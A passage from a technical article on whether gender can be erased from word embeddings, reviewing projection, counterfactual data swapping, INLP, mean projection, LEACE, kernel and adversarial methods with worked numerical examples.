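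They conclude that success in predicting a concept does not reliably show that the vectors contain features caused by that concept. In Gonen and Goldberg's test, the gender coordinate has been removed, so the classifier is even more likely to rely on whatever is correlated with gender.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between the two sources for embeddings of face photographs and chest X-rays, and it also applies to words. Imputation means inferring an attribute from a label that goes with it, such as guessing that *nurse* leaned female because it is about care. Conditional leakage is information about the attribute that remains among items with the same label. Information that showed which words about care leaned female and which leaned male would be conditional leakage.

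They also show how far imputation alone can go. Suppose that 80% of female-leaning words and 30% of male-leaning words were about care. Ranking the care words first, with no other information, would place a random female-leaning word above a random male-leaning one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. (In general, this figure is one half plus half the gap between the two shares.) A classifier that ranked the words better than this would have to be using something other than that topic, though one that did no better might still be using gender. Nobody seems to have sorted the 5,000 words from the 2019 classifier test by topic, so we can't compare its results with a ceiling of this kind.

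The same example shows why it is so hard to pass both the complete and selective tests. If every word has a care coordinate of 1 when it is about care and 0 when it isn't, female-leaning words average 0.8 and male-leaning words 0.3. To make the averages equal while keeping the distinction between topics, one would have to place female-leaning words 0.5 lower than male-leaning words on the same topic. This would remove the overall difference but create a gender difference within each topic.

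He and colleagues prove this in general for two-way labels. If a topic and an attribute are associated, any edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each topic also removes every linear trace of the topic. This would hold even for an embedding with a perfectly clean gender component, so failing to remove every trace of gender from neutral words is not in itself evidence against such a component.

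Topics alone can readily suggest a gender to language models. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) studied semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant concept in a prompt influences the generated text. For instance, a model may complete a sentence about a man who likes yellow by making him a school bus driver. They gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. The share of female answers rose from 14.2% for sentences such as "Someone was walking down the street" to 34.8% for sentences that mentioned concepts associated with women.

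The answers shifted even when the person was not involved with the concept, for example when they only walked past a shop, which is hardly evidence of gender. Averaged over all the male and female concepts, this shift was 73% as large as when the person was involved, for example by shopping there. In four models where Chen, West and Gonen could inspect the probabilities of the next word, the shift towards the stereotyped pronoun was 81% as large.

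The experiment has limited bearing on word embeddings because its models compute new vectors for each sentence, and nobody had projected a gender direction out of them. It used fixed vectors only to check the 124 gendered concepts. In GloVe, all of them were closer on average to words for the expected gender, some by as little as 0.003. The results make it more plausible that a topic can stand in for gender, but they don't show whether the residual vector of *nurse* encodes gender or only care work.

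The vectors themselves can't show this either. Suppose that c is a direction perpendicular to g, and that *nurse*, ignoring everything else about it, is

nurse = 0.5g + c

If c is the direction of care work, *nurse* is one unit of care plus half a unit of gender. But perhaps the true direction of care work is c′ = c + 0.5g, because everything to do with care tends to appear near words for women. In that case

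nurse = c′

and the word is all care and no gender. These are two descriptions of the same vector, and all its similarities to other words are the same under both. Projecting out g amounts to choosing the first description, since it counts everything along g as gender and everything perpendicular to g as something else.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls feature directions entangled when they are not perpendicular, and gives gender and profession in word embeddings as an example. Moving a vector along one of these directions also changes the other feature. Some entanglement may come from the features themselves. For instance, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so the toxicity and sentiment directions are unlikely to be perpendicular.

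Choosing between the two descriptions of *nurse* requires information from outside the embedding. Kumar, Tan and Sharma define a concept as causing a feature if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. For a word embedding, the input is the training text. By this definition, *nurse* and *caregiver* are neighbours because of gender only to the extent that they would move apart if someone changed the gender of the people in the text and retrained the vectors.

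## What in the training text creates the direction and the residue?

Hall Maudslay and colleagues made a change of this kind in 2019 by swapping male and female words in the training text. To interpret their results, it helps to know how a text determines the vectors and what kind of text would confine gender to a single direction.

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec never builds a table of word counts, but Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that its skip-gram method implicitly approximates one. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes their work as foundational. Each entry in the table is a pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a word c is near a word w with how common c is overall:

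PMI(w, c) = log [ P(c | w) / P(c) ]

If *she* made up 1% of all words but 4% of the words near *nurse*, their PMI would be log 4, or about 1.39. A PMI of zero means two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they occur together less often.

Skip-gram training would reach its best possible result if

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log n

for every word vector w and every neighbour vector c, where n is the number of randomly drawn words that the program uses for each real neighbour. A few hundred numbers per word can't exactly reproduce a table with tens of thousands of columns, so the equation holds only approximately. Researchers call the gap reconstruction error. GloVe approximates a similar table, made of the logarithms of the counts.

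### When are the differences parallel?

If we ignore reconstruction error and subtract the equation for *king* from the one for *queen*, the overall frequency of c and the constant log n both cancel:

(queen − king) · c = log [ P(c | queen) / P(c | king) ]

The same holds for woman − man. If the two ratios agree for every c, the two differences have the same dot product with every neighbour vector, so they are the same vector if the neighbour vectors span the space. GloVe's designers had assumed this link between ratios and differences, and Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved it for skip-gram in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018).

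Equal differences must also have equal lengths. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the distance between two word vectors depends only on how readily the words occur near each other, which they measure with a quantity called csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = log [ P(x | y) · P(y | x) ]

If all male–female pairs differed by the same vector, they would all have the same csPMI. On Wikipedia, the variance of csPMI was 2.897 across the "family" pairs of a standard analogy test, such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, and 0.345 across well-known countries and their capitals. If the logarithms are natural, the product of the two probabilities typically differs from its average by a factor of about 5.5 for the family pairs and 1.8 for the capitals. Analogy arithmetic, with the input words excluded, solved 83.6% of the family analogies and 95.4% of the capital ones. Across all 14 relations,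 accuracy and variance had a correlation of −0.70.

Male–female pairs fit the theory less well than country–capital pairs do, but better than country–currency pairs, where the variance was 4.008 and the accuracy 9.2%. However, csPMI is only a rough guide to real vectors, since its correlation with squared distance was about 0.5 in magnitude.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, divide the gap between the result of the arithmetic and *queen* into two kinds of error. Paraphrase error is the difference between the words that surround passages containing both *queen* and *man* and the words that surround passages containing both *king* and *woman*. Dependence error reflects how much more or less often the words in each pair occur together than they would by chance. It cancels if this dependence is the same for both pairs.

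Allen and Hospedales calculated these errors in a small corpus for *queen* and other possible answers, and *queen* had the smallest total. They worked through only this analogy, and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that the account holds in practice.

### Words built from independent attributes

Neither proof explains why a text should have matching ratios. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that closely resembles componential analysis. In its model, a word is a list of two-valued attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal. Each attribute multiplies how often two words occur together by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are.

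Suppose, with invented numbers, that two words of the same gender occur together 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and two words of different genders 0.5 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying them gives this table:

| | near *princess* | near *prince* | near *actress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| king | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| woman | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
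| man | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

*Queen* is three times as common as *king* near *princess* and *actress*, and a third as common near *prince*. The same ratios hold for *woman* and *man*. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each word's row becomes the sum of a gender part and a royalty part. In simulations with eight attributes and all 256 possible words, analogy arithmetic was always right once the vectors had at least eight coordinates.

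If both values of every attribute are equally common, as in these simulations, gender has its own axis in the vectors. Projecting out that axis would leave *king* and *queen* with identical residual vectors without affecting royalty, and nobody could recover a word's gender afterwards. Flipping the gender coordinate would turn one word into the other. Gender would therefore pass all four tests of a separable component.

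English violates the independence assumption. People write "male nurse" more readily than "male surgeon" because they tend to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected. How strongly *male* is associated with a job title therefore depends on the job, whereas in the model, gender has the same effect on every word.

Gender also correlates with other attributes across the vocabulary. In English, for example, words about care lean female more often than words about engines do. These correlations leave information about gender in the residual vectors even if each attribute has its own perfectly separate direction. The model largely lacks them because it starts with a word for every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies still worked well in a 12-attribute version after they deleted 85% of the words, but they deleted words at random, so gender remained almost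 uncorrelated with the other attributes.

Korchinski and colleagues did not test independence for gender specifically. The limitations they name are words with several senses, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. When attributes have only two values, their model also has no neutral words, since each word must be either feminine or masculine, but they note that allowing more values is easy. The differences within real gender pairs are not perfectly parallel, but this does not prove that independence fails, because random noise in the counts also makes them less parallel.

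The gender direction comes from many small differences in how often *king* and *queen* occur near other words, rather than from sentences that mention both. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020 that analogies survive when such co-occurrences are removed from the training text. Korchinski and colleagues took a table of co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and deleted the entries that count the two words of a pair together, and accuracy hardly changed. In a model with eight attributes, such a deletion affects 256 of 65,536 entries, or 0.4%.

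In 2025, Karkada and colleagues studied the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table. Korchinski and colleagues report that these patterns already separate aspects of meaning, and that analogies at first become more accurate as the embedding includes more of the patterns.

### What an unbiased text would be

Since the vectors approximate a table, editing the vectors amounts to editing the table. In their 2019 paper on undesirable associations, Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to prove the result mentioned earlier, that under certain conditions removing the span of the pair differences is equivalent to training on an unbiased text.

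"Unbiased" means that each word outside a list of pairs, such as man–woman and king–queen, has the same table entry with both members of every pair. This includes words that are gendered by definition, so if man–woman were the only pair, *aunt* would have to be as strongly associated with *man* as with *woman*.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x and y be the two words of a pair, and x′ and y′ their neighbour vectors. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, a word w is unbiased when

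w · (x′ − y′) = 0

Suppose also that each word's neighbour vector is its word vector multiplied by the same positive number λ. The left side then equals λ w · (x − y). Projecting out x − y makes this zero, and projecting out the span of all the pair differences makes it zero for every pair on the list.

The requirement about neighbour vectors is doubtful. If it held, w · w′ would be λ times the squared length of w, so no word could have a negative entry with itself. The whole table would also have to be positive semi-definite, which is a stronger condition. Allen and Hospedales point out that tables from typical texts don't satisfy it, so the two kinds of vector can't be the same. In a revised version of their paper on analogies, Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised, but argue that these conditions can still help explain what happens in real embeddings.

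The proof also shows only that the edited vectors correspond to a table that fits the definition, not that anyone could write a text with that table.

The theorem may seem to contradict the recovery tests, in which words kept their gender lean after the projection. One reason it doesn't is that the 2016 procedure, which removes only one component and rescales the vectors, fails to meet the conditions. But even a projection that met every condition could leave the lean recoverable, as an invented example with two coordinates shows. Let the first coordinate be gender and the second care work, with *woman* at (1, 0), *man* at (−1, 0), *nurse* and *caregiver* both at (0.5, 1), and *mechanic* at (−0.5, −1). If neighbour vectors equal word vectors, these are the entries for *nurse*:

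| *nurse* with | Before the projection | After |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.5 | 0 |
| man | −0.5 | 0 |
| caregiver | 1.25 | 1 |
| mechanic | −1.25 | −1 |

*Nurse* is now unbiased by the theorem's definition, but it is still close to *caregiver* and far from *mechanic*. Anyone who knew which gender those two words were originally associated with could guess the same for *nurse*. The definition covers only a word's associations with the listed pairs, while clustering and neighbour counts depend on its associations with other neutral words.

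### Does training amplify gender?

Researchers can also use the equations to check whether the gender in an embedding was already in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues measure a word's gender by its relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the usual gender coordinate computed with word vectors at their original lengths.

If a single pair such as *woman* and *man* defines the gender direction, RIPA has a direct interpretation. Without reconstruction error, and up to a constant, it would equal

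log [ P(w | woman) / P(w | man) ] / |woman − man|

The distance in the denominator depends on csPMI, so one can estimate the whole expression from counts alone. Any difference between this estimate and the real coordinate must come from the training. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the comparison for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over the ten pairs from 2016. Negative numbers mean female:

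| | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| Average size, 164 words such as *queen* | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Average size, 68 stereotyped words such as *nurse* | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Average size, 200 other words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

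Training roughly doubled the gender association of words that are gendered by definition and increased that of stereotyped words by almost 80%. Randomly chosen words outside these two groups did not change significantly on average. Individual words could shift in either direction. *Architect*, for example, leaned slightly female in the text but male in the embedding.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to what they call second-order similarity. *Nurse* and *woman* can end up close because they occur near each other, and also because both occur near the same other words. The vectors have too few coordinates to fit every entry separately, so words with similar rows can move closer together during training. If this explanation is right, it also applies to the residue. *Nurse* and *receptionist* would move closer if both often occurred near *she* and *Mrs*, even if no sentence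 mentioned both jobs.

The comparison relies on two constants that the researchers had to estimate, but a wrong scale would affect all words about equally, so it can't explain why only two of the groups became more gendered. The choice of words is a more serious concern. The third group was a random sample, but the first two come from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues found by searching another word2vec embedding for differences nearly parallel to she − he. Words that stand out in one embedding will probably stand out in a similar one, so part of the apparent amplification could come from how the lists were made.

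### Swapping words in the text

Editing the training text can change gendered contexts while leaving topics as they are. In 2018, Lu and colleagues proposed counterfactual data augmentation, which copies the text, swaps the words in 124 gendered pairs, and adds the copy to the original. For example, "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen" in the copy.

Swapping gendered words but not first names would turn a passage about Elizabeth, a queen, into one about Elizabeth, a king. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a version that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person. But then a passage about Tom, who "is a successful and powerful executive", appears twice with *he* in it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that this could strengthen the association between *he* and *executive*.

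"It's All in the Name" makes two changes to counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a gender-swapped copy of the training text. The first, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half and adds no copy. Duplicating a text makes nearly every word's count an even number, which never happens in natural text. Substitution avoids this, though the effect on the vectors was not tested.

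The second change, the names intervention, swaps first names too. It uses United States Social Security records to pair the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, matching names that are similar both in frequency and in how strongly they belong to one gender. Pairing *John* with *Taylor*, a name people of either sex have, would often turn a male Taylor into a John and leave the gender unchanged. Pairing *James* with the rare name *Sybil* would put *Sybil* mostly in male contexts. A program that recognises names keeps words like *rose* and *mark* from being swapped when they aren't names.

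If the augmentation caught every gendered word, any neutral word would occur equally often near *she* and near *he*. The text would then be unbiased in the sense of the theorem, at least for the listed pairs. Substitution achieves this only on average. But *girl* would still occur more often near *she*, and *boy* near *he*, because swapping turns a document that calls a girl *she* into one that calls a boy *he*. Swapping therefore removes the differences between *girl* and *boy* only in the columns for neutral words.

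The results for words with definitional gender fit this well. Embeddings trained on swapped newspaper text made fewer errors than the original embeddings on the analogies that should still hold after the edit. The original embeddings got 9.3% wrong, and the best version of the projection got 27.1% wrong. Embeddings trained on swapped Wikipedia text also did slightly better than the originals, though the difference was not always significant.

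As the recovery tests showed, swapping with names also broke up the clusters among the 1,000 most gendered words more than projection did. But the clustering score exaggerates the difference, because it drops steeply after only a few mistakes. The table converts the scores into the share of words in the right group, assuming two groups of equal size with equally many errors in each:

| | Newspaper score | In the right group | Wikipedia score | In the right group |
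|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Projection with names equalised | 0.89 | 98–99% | 0.99 | 99.9% |
| Text swapped, including names | 0.42 | 86% | 0.61 | 92% |

So even after the swap, roughly nine out of ten words would still be grouped by their former gender lean. The classifier's 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia supports the same conclusion. Most of the division between the words therefore doesn't depend on whether they occurred near *she* or *he*, or near *Mary* or *John*.

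The swap broke up the clusters more than the projection did, which suggests that gendered contexts contribute to the residue. It's hard to tell how much, partly because Hall Maudslay and colleagues don't mention leaving names or other gendered words out of the 1,000 words. Swapping makes the contexts of paired names alike, so names would stop clustering by gender, whereas equalising places paired names on opposite sides of the gender direction, so they would still cluster. If the 1,000 words included many names, much of the gap between the two methods would come from the names, and little from words like *nurse*. Swapping without names doesn't make the names' contexts alike, and it failed to break up the clusters.

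The associations that survive the swap aren't purely topical either. *Breastfeed* and *uterus* have no male counterparts to swap with, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues note, so words that occurred near them still do. The same is true of a word like *bubbly*, if writers apply it mainly to women. Swapping the pronoun in "she was a bubbly receptionist" leaves *bubbly* next to *receptionist*.

The swap may also have missed some gendered words. After a complete swap, scientific words should be about as closely associated with male words, rather than female ones, as words for the arts are. But on Wikipedia, the effect size for this difference fell only from 1.51 to 1.37. Small remaining differences could produce such a value, because the effect size is divided by the spread of the scores and so doesn't shrink when all the scores shrink together.

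Even with a perfect swap, we could not tell how much of the residue comes from gendered contexts. When many weak cues indicate the same lean, removing half of them may barely change how many words a program sorts correctly. The 86% and 92% results show that the other cues are enough to sort most of the words, but the gendered contexts might also have been enough on their own. To find out, we would have to keep those contexts and remove the differences in topic, which is much harder to do by swapping words.

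## Can a more thorough erasure remove gender?

If a classifier can recover gender from the residual vectors, its weights form a direction along which the two groups of words differ. Projecting out that direction as well makes the classifier useless, and one can then train another on what is left.

### Thirty-five rounds of projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words and chose 7,500 words from each end of the he − she axis, plus 7,500 with coordinates near zero as a neutral class. In each of 35 rounds, they trained a linear support vector machine to tell the three classes apart and projected its weights out of every vector.

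| | Before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, male or female | 100% | 49.3% |
| Small neural network, male or female | – | 85.0% |
| Overlap of two k-means clusters with the former leanings | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of lean with bias by neighbours, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

After the erasure, a neural network with one hidden layer still classifies 85% of the words correctly, and a profession's neighbours still largely reveal its former gender lean. The first and third rows show almost no remaining gender, since guessing would give the linear classifier 50% and an overlap of 0.31% corresponds to about 53% of words in the right group.

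An invented example shows how all four results can be true at once. Suppose the edited vectors have two coordinates, and the words fall into four equally large topics:

| Topic | Position | Former lean |
|---|---|---|
| fashion | (1, 1) | female |
| childcare | (−1, −1) | female |
| football | (1, −1) | male |
| engines | (−1, 1) | male |

The female-leaning words and the male-leaning words both average to (0, 0). K-means with two clusters would pair adjacent corners, for example fashion with football, so each cluster would be half female and half male. But the nearest neighbours of a fashion word are other fashion words, which all leaned female, and a curved boundary can perfectly separate the female-leaning words from the male-leaning ones.

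INLP leaves close neighbours together because, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove, projecting out a direction changes the distance between two words by no more than the difference between their coordinates along it. If two words lean equally far the same way, their distance doesn't change. They also point out that *chemist* may still have male-leaning neighbours simply because other scientific words leaned male before the projection.

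In their tests after INLP, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, but the neural network reached 85%. This difference is hard to explain. A recovery test with only the support vector machine would have made the erasure look complete.

### Learned and hand-picked directions

Ravfogel and colleagues also checked whether INLP works better only because it removes more directions. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier got 54.4% of the words right. When they instead removed the differences within the ten gendered pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, the classifier got 80.7% right.

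The ten removed differences included she − he itself, so nothing remained along the labelling axis, yet a linear classifier still sorted 80.7% of the words correctly. This also suggests that the mismatch between the labelling axis and the removed direction can't fully explain the 2019 recovery tests.

The comparison may be uneven. Ravfogel and colleagues count ten rounds as ten directions, but a linear classifier for three classes has a weight vector for each class. If they included the neutral class here too, ten rounds could have removed up to 30 directions, and all 35 rounds could have removed up to 105 of the 300 dimensions.

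They conclude that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways, and that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". This would count against the idea that gender is a separable component. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026), a study of gender in a Dutch language model, still cites the claim in this form.

### One direction is enough

For a two-valued label, however, removing one direction can be enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting the label. *LEACE* proves that they fail exactly when both groups have the same average vector.

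A linear classifier gives each word a score, a·w + b, where a is its list of weights and b a constant. If the two groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score. Training minimises a penalty for wrong scores, called the loss. In logistic regression and support vector machines the loss is convex, so the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Within each group, replacing every word's score with the common average therefore never raises the average loss, so the classifier can do no better than give all words the same score. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference gives logistic regression a lower loss than any constant score.

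This guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. In the four-topic example, a straight line could separate out the fashion words and label everything else male, which would be right for three of the four topics even though the averages are equal. Ordinary training wouldn't choose that line, because the penalty for placing the childcare words so far on the wrong side outweighs the gain. He et al. also note that when the averages are equal, a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

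To make the averages equal, one can subtract the average male-leaning vector from the average female-leaning one and project out the difference, m:

new w = w − [(m·w) / (m·m)] m

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this mean projection. They repeated the INLP experiments with it, on the same kind of GloVe vectors:

| | INLP | Mean projection |
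|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Non-linear classifier | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Correlation of lean with bias by neighbours, professions | 0.734 | 0.745 |

The first row is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three classes. Mean projection removes two directions when there are three classes, because their averages have two independent differences, and one direction when there are two classes. The paper reports that INLP needs 10 to 15 rounds for the same effect. Yet mean projection leaves no more gender than INLP does for a non-linear classifier to find, and about as much in the neighbourhoods.

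INLP needs many rounds because a support vector machine depends mostly on the words nearest the boundary. Its weights can therefore point well away from m, and projecting them out removes only part of the difference between the averages. If the weights had a cosine of 0.5 with what remained of m in every round, each projection would leave 87% of the remaining difference, and 24% of the original difference would remain after ten rounds. All ten directions would have helped to predict gender, even though the groups' averages differed along only one direction from the start.

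So the number of rounds doesn't measure how many dimensions gender has. *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors* (Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov, 2021) used INLP to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from skip-gram vectors with 200 coordinates. Five rounds of 40 directions each covered the whole space, even though the vectors encode more than grammar. If the 40 directions correspond to 40 parts of speech, removing the differences between their averages would have taken at most 39 directions.

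The directions from later rounds may also have little to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on short biographies, representing each one by the sum of its FastText word vectors, and listed the words that point most nearly along each direction:

| Round | Male end | Female end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | his, he, himself | herself, she, her |
| 2 | himself, him, Gavin | Hatha, midwifery, feminist |
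| 3 | Mark, Jon, Darren | Actress, Zumba, Diana |
| 4 | Gordon, he, wind | hers, recipe, cookbooks |
| 5 | 1935, 1955, namely | Roots, Issue, yoga |
| 6 | M, Mickey, KS | Vietnam, Subject, Elle |

The method starts with pronouns and soon reaches topics associated with women, such as midwifery and cookbooks. By the sixth round, the two ends of the direction have no clear connection to men and women. The method used 150 classifiers on these vectors, so it removed most of the directions after the sixth round.

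The success of a single projection doesn't show that gender is one-dimensional. The averages of any two groups of words differ by a single vector, so removing that one direction always makes them equal. This would work even if the words were grouped by whether they lean towards *pizza* or *Tuesday*. The variation among gendered pairs is a better guide to dimension, and Kresin and colleagues needed five components to account for nearly 80% of it.

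### The smallest edit

Mean projection moves every word along m until its coordinate there is zero. *LEACE* derives the edit that defeats linear classifiers while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance each word moves. For two classes, the formula reduces to

new w = w − [k·(w − μ) / (k·m)] m, with k = Σ⁻¹m

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE also moves words along m, but k determines how far. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot, since a high value there is weak evidence of a word's group.

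Suppose word vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, and m = (1, 1), so k = (1, 0.25). Mean projection moves a word at (0, 2) to (−1, 1), while LEACE moves it only to (−0.4, 1.6). Over all words, the average squared change is 2.5 with mean projection and 1.6 with LEACE.

Ravfogel and colleagues argued that perpendicular projection does the least harm because it moves each vector to the closest point with a coordinate of zero along the chosen direction. This is true for a fixed direction, but LEACE does less harm because it only requires the groups' averages to be equal. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least.

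Linear edits are not meant to stop a non-linear classifier from predicting gender. In the four-topic example, the averages are already equal, so mean projection and LEACE would both leave every word vector unchanged.

### Removing gender along a curve

Adding a third coordinate to each word, the product of its first two, makes the four topics easy to separate by gender. This product is 1 for fashion and childcare and −1 for football and engines, so it equals gender, and projecting it out would remove the distinction. Kernel methods use a larger space with extra coordinates of this kind without computing them, because a function called a kernel gives the dot product of any two words in that space.

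Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, used kernels to find a curved version of the gender direction. They applied the principal component analysis of 2016 to the gendered pairs in the larger space. The similarity of two words after the projection is then

κ(w, v) − t(w) t(v)

where κ is the kernel and t(w) is the word's coordinate along the new direction. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, this is the earlier formula w·v − (w·g)(v·g). If they removed several directions, they subtracted one such product for each.

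They removed gender from all words, including *mother* and *king*, and repeated two of the 2019 tests. RBF, sigmoid and Laplace are kernels that add different kinds of extra coordinates:

| | Original | Linear | RBF | Sigmoid | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, word2vec | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Classifier, GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| Bias by neighbours, word2vec | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
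| Bias by neighbours, GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |

None of the non-linear versions is clearly better than the linear one, and the Laplace kernel is mostly worse. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias. However, the classifier is still at least 70% accurate in every column, so the table shows only that these kernels don't remove the gender information that the linear method leaves behind. Both versions learn gender from the same few word pairs, and *she* and *he* may not contain the information that connects *nurse* with *caregiver*, whatever the kernel. Vargas and Cotterell caution that another non-linear method might work better.

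The 70.2% is also much lower than the 88.88% that Gonen and Goldberg found with the same type of classifier, the same vectors and the same numbers of words. One difference is that Gonen and Goldberg left out words with definitional gender, while Vargas and Cotterell neutralised them like any others. No experiment shows whether this accounts for the gap.

In GloVe, the linear removal unexpectedly and substantially reversed the association of male names with science and female names with the arts. The effect size, which ranges from −2 to 2, went from 1.281 to −1.074. The p-value of 0.985 after removal doesn't show that the bias is gone, because it comes from a one-sided test, which ignores associations in the opposite direction.

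In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) took their directions from labelled words instead of pairs, using the male-leaning and female-leaning words from the INLP experiments. They searched the larger space for the direction whose removal most worsened a gender classifier's performance, while the classifier adapted to each attempt. Since the result exists only in the larger space, they trained a neural network to translate it back into ordinary word vectors.

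Before the erasure, every type of classifier could identify gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier with a polynomial kernel got only 59% right on vectors made with exactly the same kernel, but 98% when its kernel was from the same family with different settings. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97% whichever kernel the erasure used, and combining several kernels didn't help. The researchers had hoped to find a single larger space that contained all the gender information, and they call complete non-linear erasure an open problem.

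The classifier with an RBF kernel, which had failed completely after INLP, reached 93% to 96% here. The two experiments differ in several ways, including how many directions they removed and whether they rescaled the vectors. The contrasting results are another reason not to take one classifier's failure as proof that gender is gone.

### Training against an adversary

An adversary is a second program that tries to predict gender from the vectors during training, which penalises whatever helps it succeed. Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial training to be as superficial as the 2016 procedure, because it usually relies on the same gender direction.

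*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) tests this expectation on a very small embedding of 1,312 words, all from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. After ordinary word2vec training, Kenna ran another 750 passes through the text with an adversary trained to predict each word's coordinate along he − she.

| | Original | After projection | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
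| Clustering of the most gendered words | 99.4% | 88.9% | 66% |
| Correlation of lean with bias by neighbours | 0.884 | 0.693 | 0.431 |

This is the largest drop in the neighbour correlation of any method in this section, which makes sense because retraining, unlike projection, can move every word separately. But Kenna did not test whether words kept the rest of their meaning, so the neighbourhoods may have lost gender or may just have become less orderly. The text is also a novella about one family, in which *he* mostly refers to Gregor Samsa, so a word's "gender" may be little more than the scenes it appears in.

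An adversary's failure to detect an attribute also does not reliably show that the attribute has been removed. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg in which an attribute seemed well hidden from the adversary, but newly trained classifiers with the same design could often still extract it.

### Independence and its limits

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that non-linear classifiers can still recover an attribute after existing erasure methods are applied, because those methods miss part of the statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute. Their method aims to remove this dependence too, and does so gradually, so they can track how much useful information is lost along the way. It preserves more when the model already separates different attributes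 better. Tracking this loss for gender in a word embedding would test whether erasure is both complete and selective, since removing a separable component should lose little other information.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes an encoder that turns each vector into a code statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector from the code and the attribute's value. If both requirements are met exactly, no classifier of any kind can find the attribute in the code, and giving the decoder a different value changes the attribute in the rebuilt vector, as the recombinable test requires.

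Meeting both requirements would still not show that gender is a natural part of word meaning. Suppose that three female-leaning words have the values 2, 5 and 9 on some coordinate, and three male-leaning words have −4, 0 and 1. If we replace each value with its rank within its own group, both groups become 1, 2 and 3. A word's rank then doesn't reveal its group, but its rank and group together determine its original value. The word at 5 has rank 2, so changing its group to male gives it the value 0. The same method works for an arbitrary grouping, such as words that lean toward *pizza* and words that lean toward *Tuesday*. As with the simple split into w·g and w⊥, the test is whether the changed vectors make sense, for example whether *king* with a female value lands near *queen*.

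### Moving neighbours apart and removing frequency

RAN-Debias, introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, directly changes a word's neighbourhood. It moves a gender-neutral word away from neighbours whose similarity to it depends heavily on the gender direction, while keeping the word close to its original position and reducing its gender coordinate. It uses several knowledge bases to identify neutral words, rather than an embedding that may itself be biased.

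The ranks of some of *nurse*'s neighbours show the effect:

| Neighbour of *nurse* | GloVe | 2016 procedure | GN-GloVe | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| woman | 25 | 144 | 237 | 97 |
| girlfriend | 32 | 74 | 60 | 178 |

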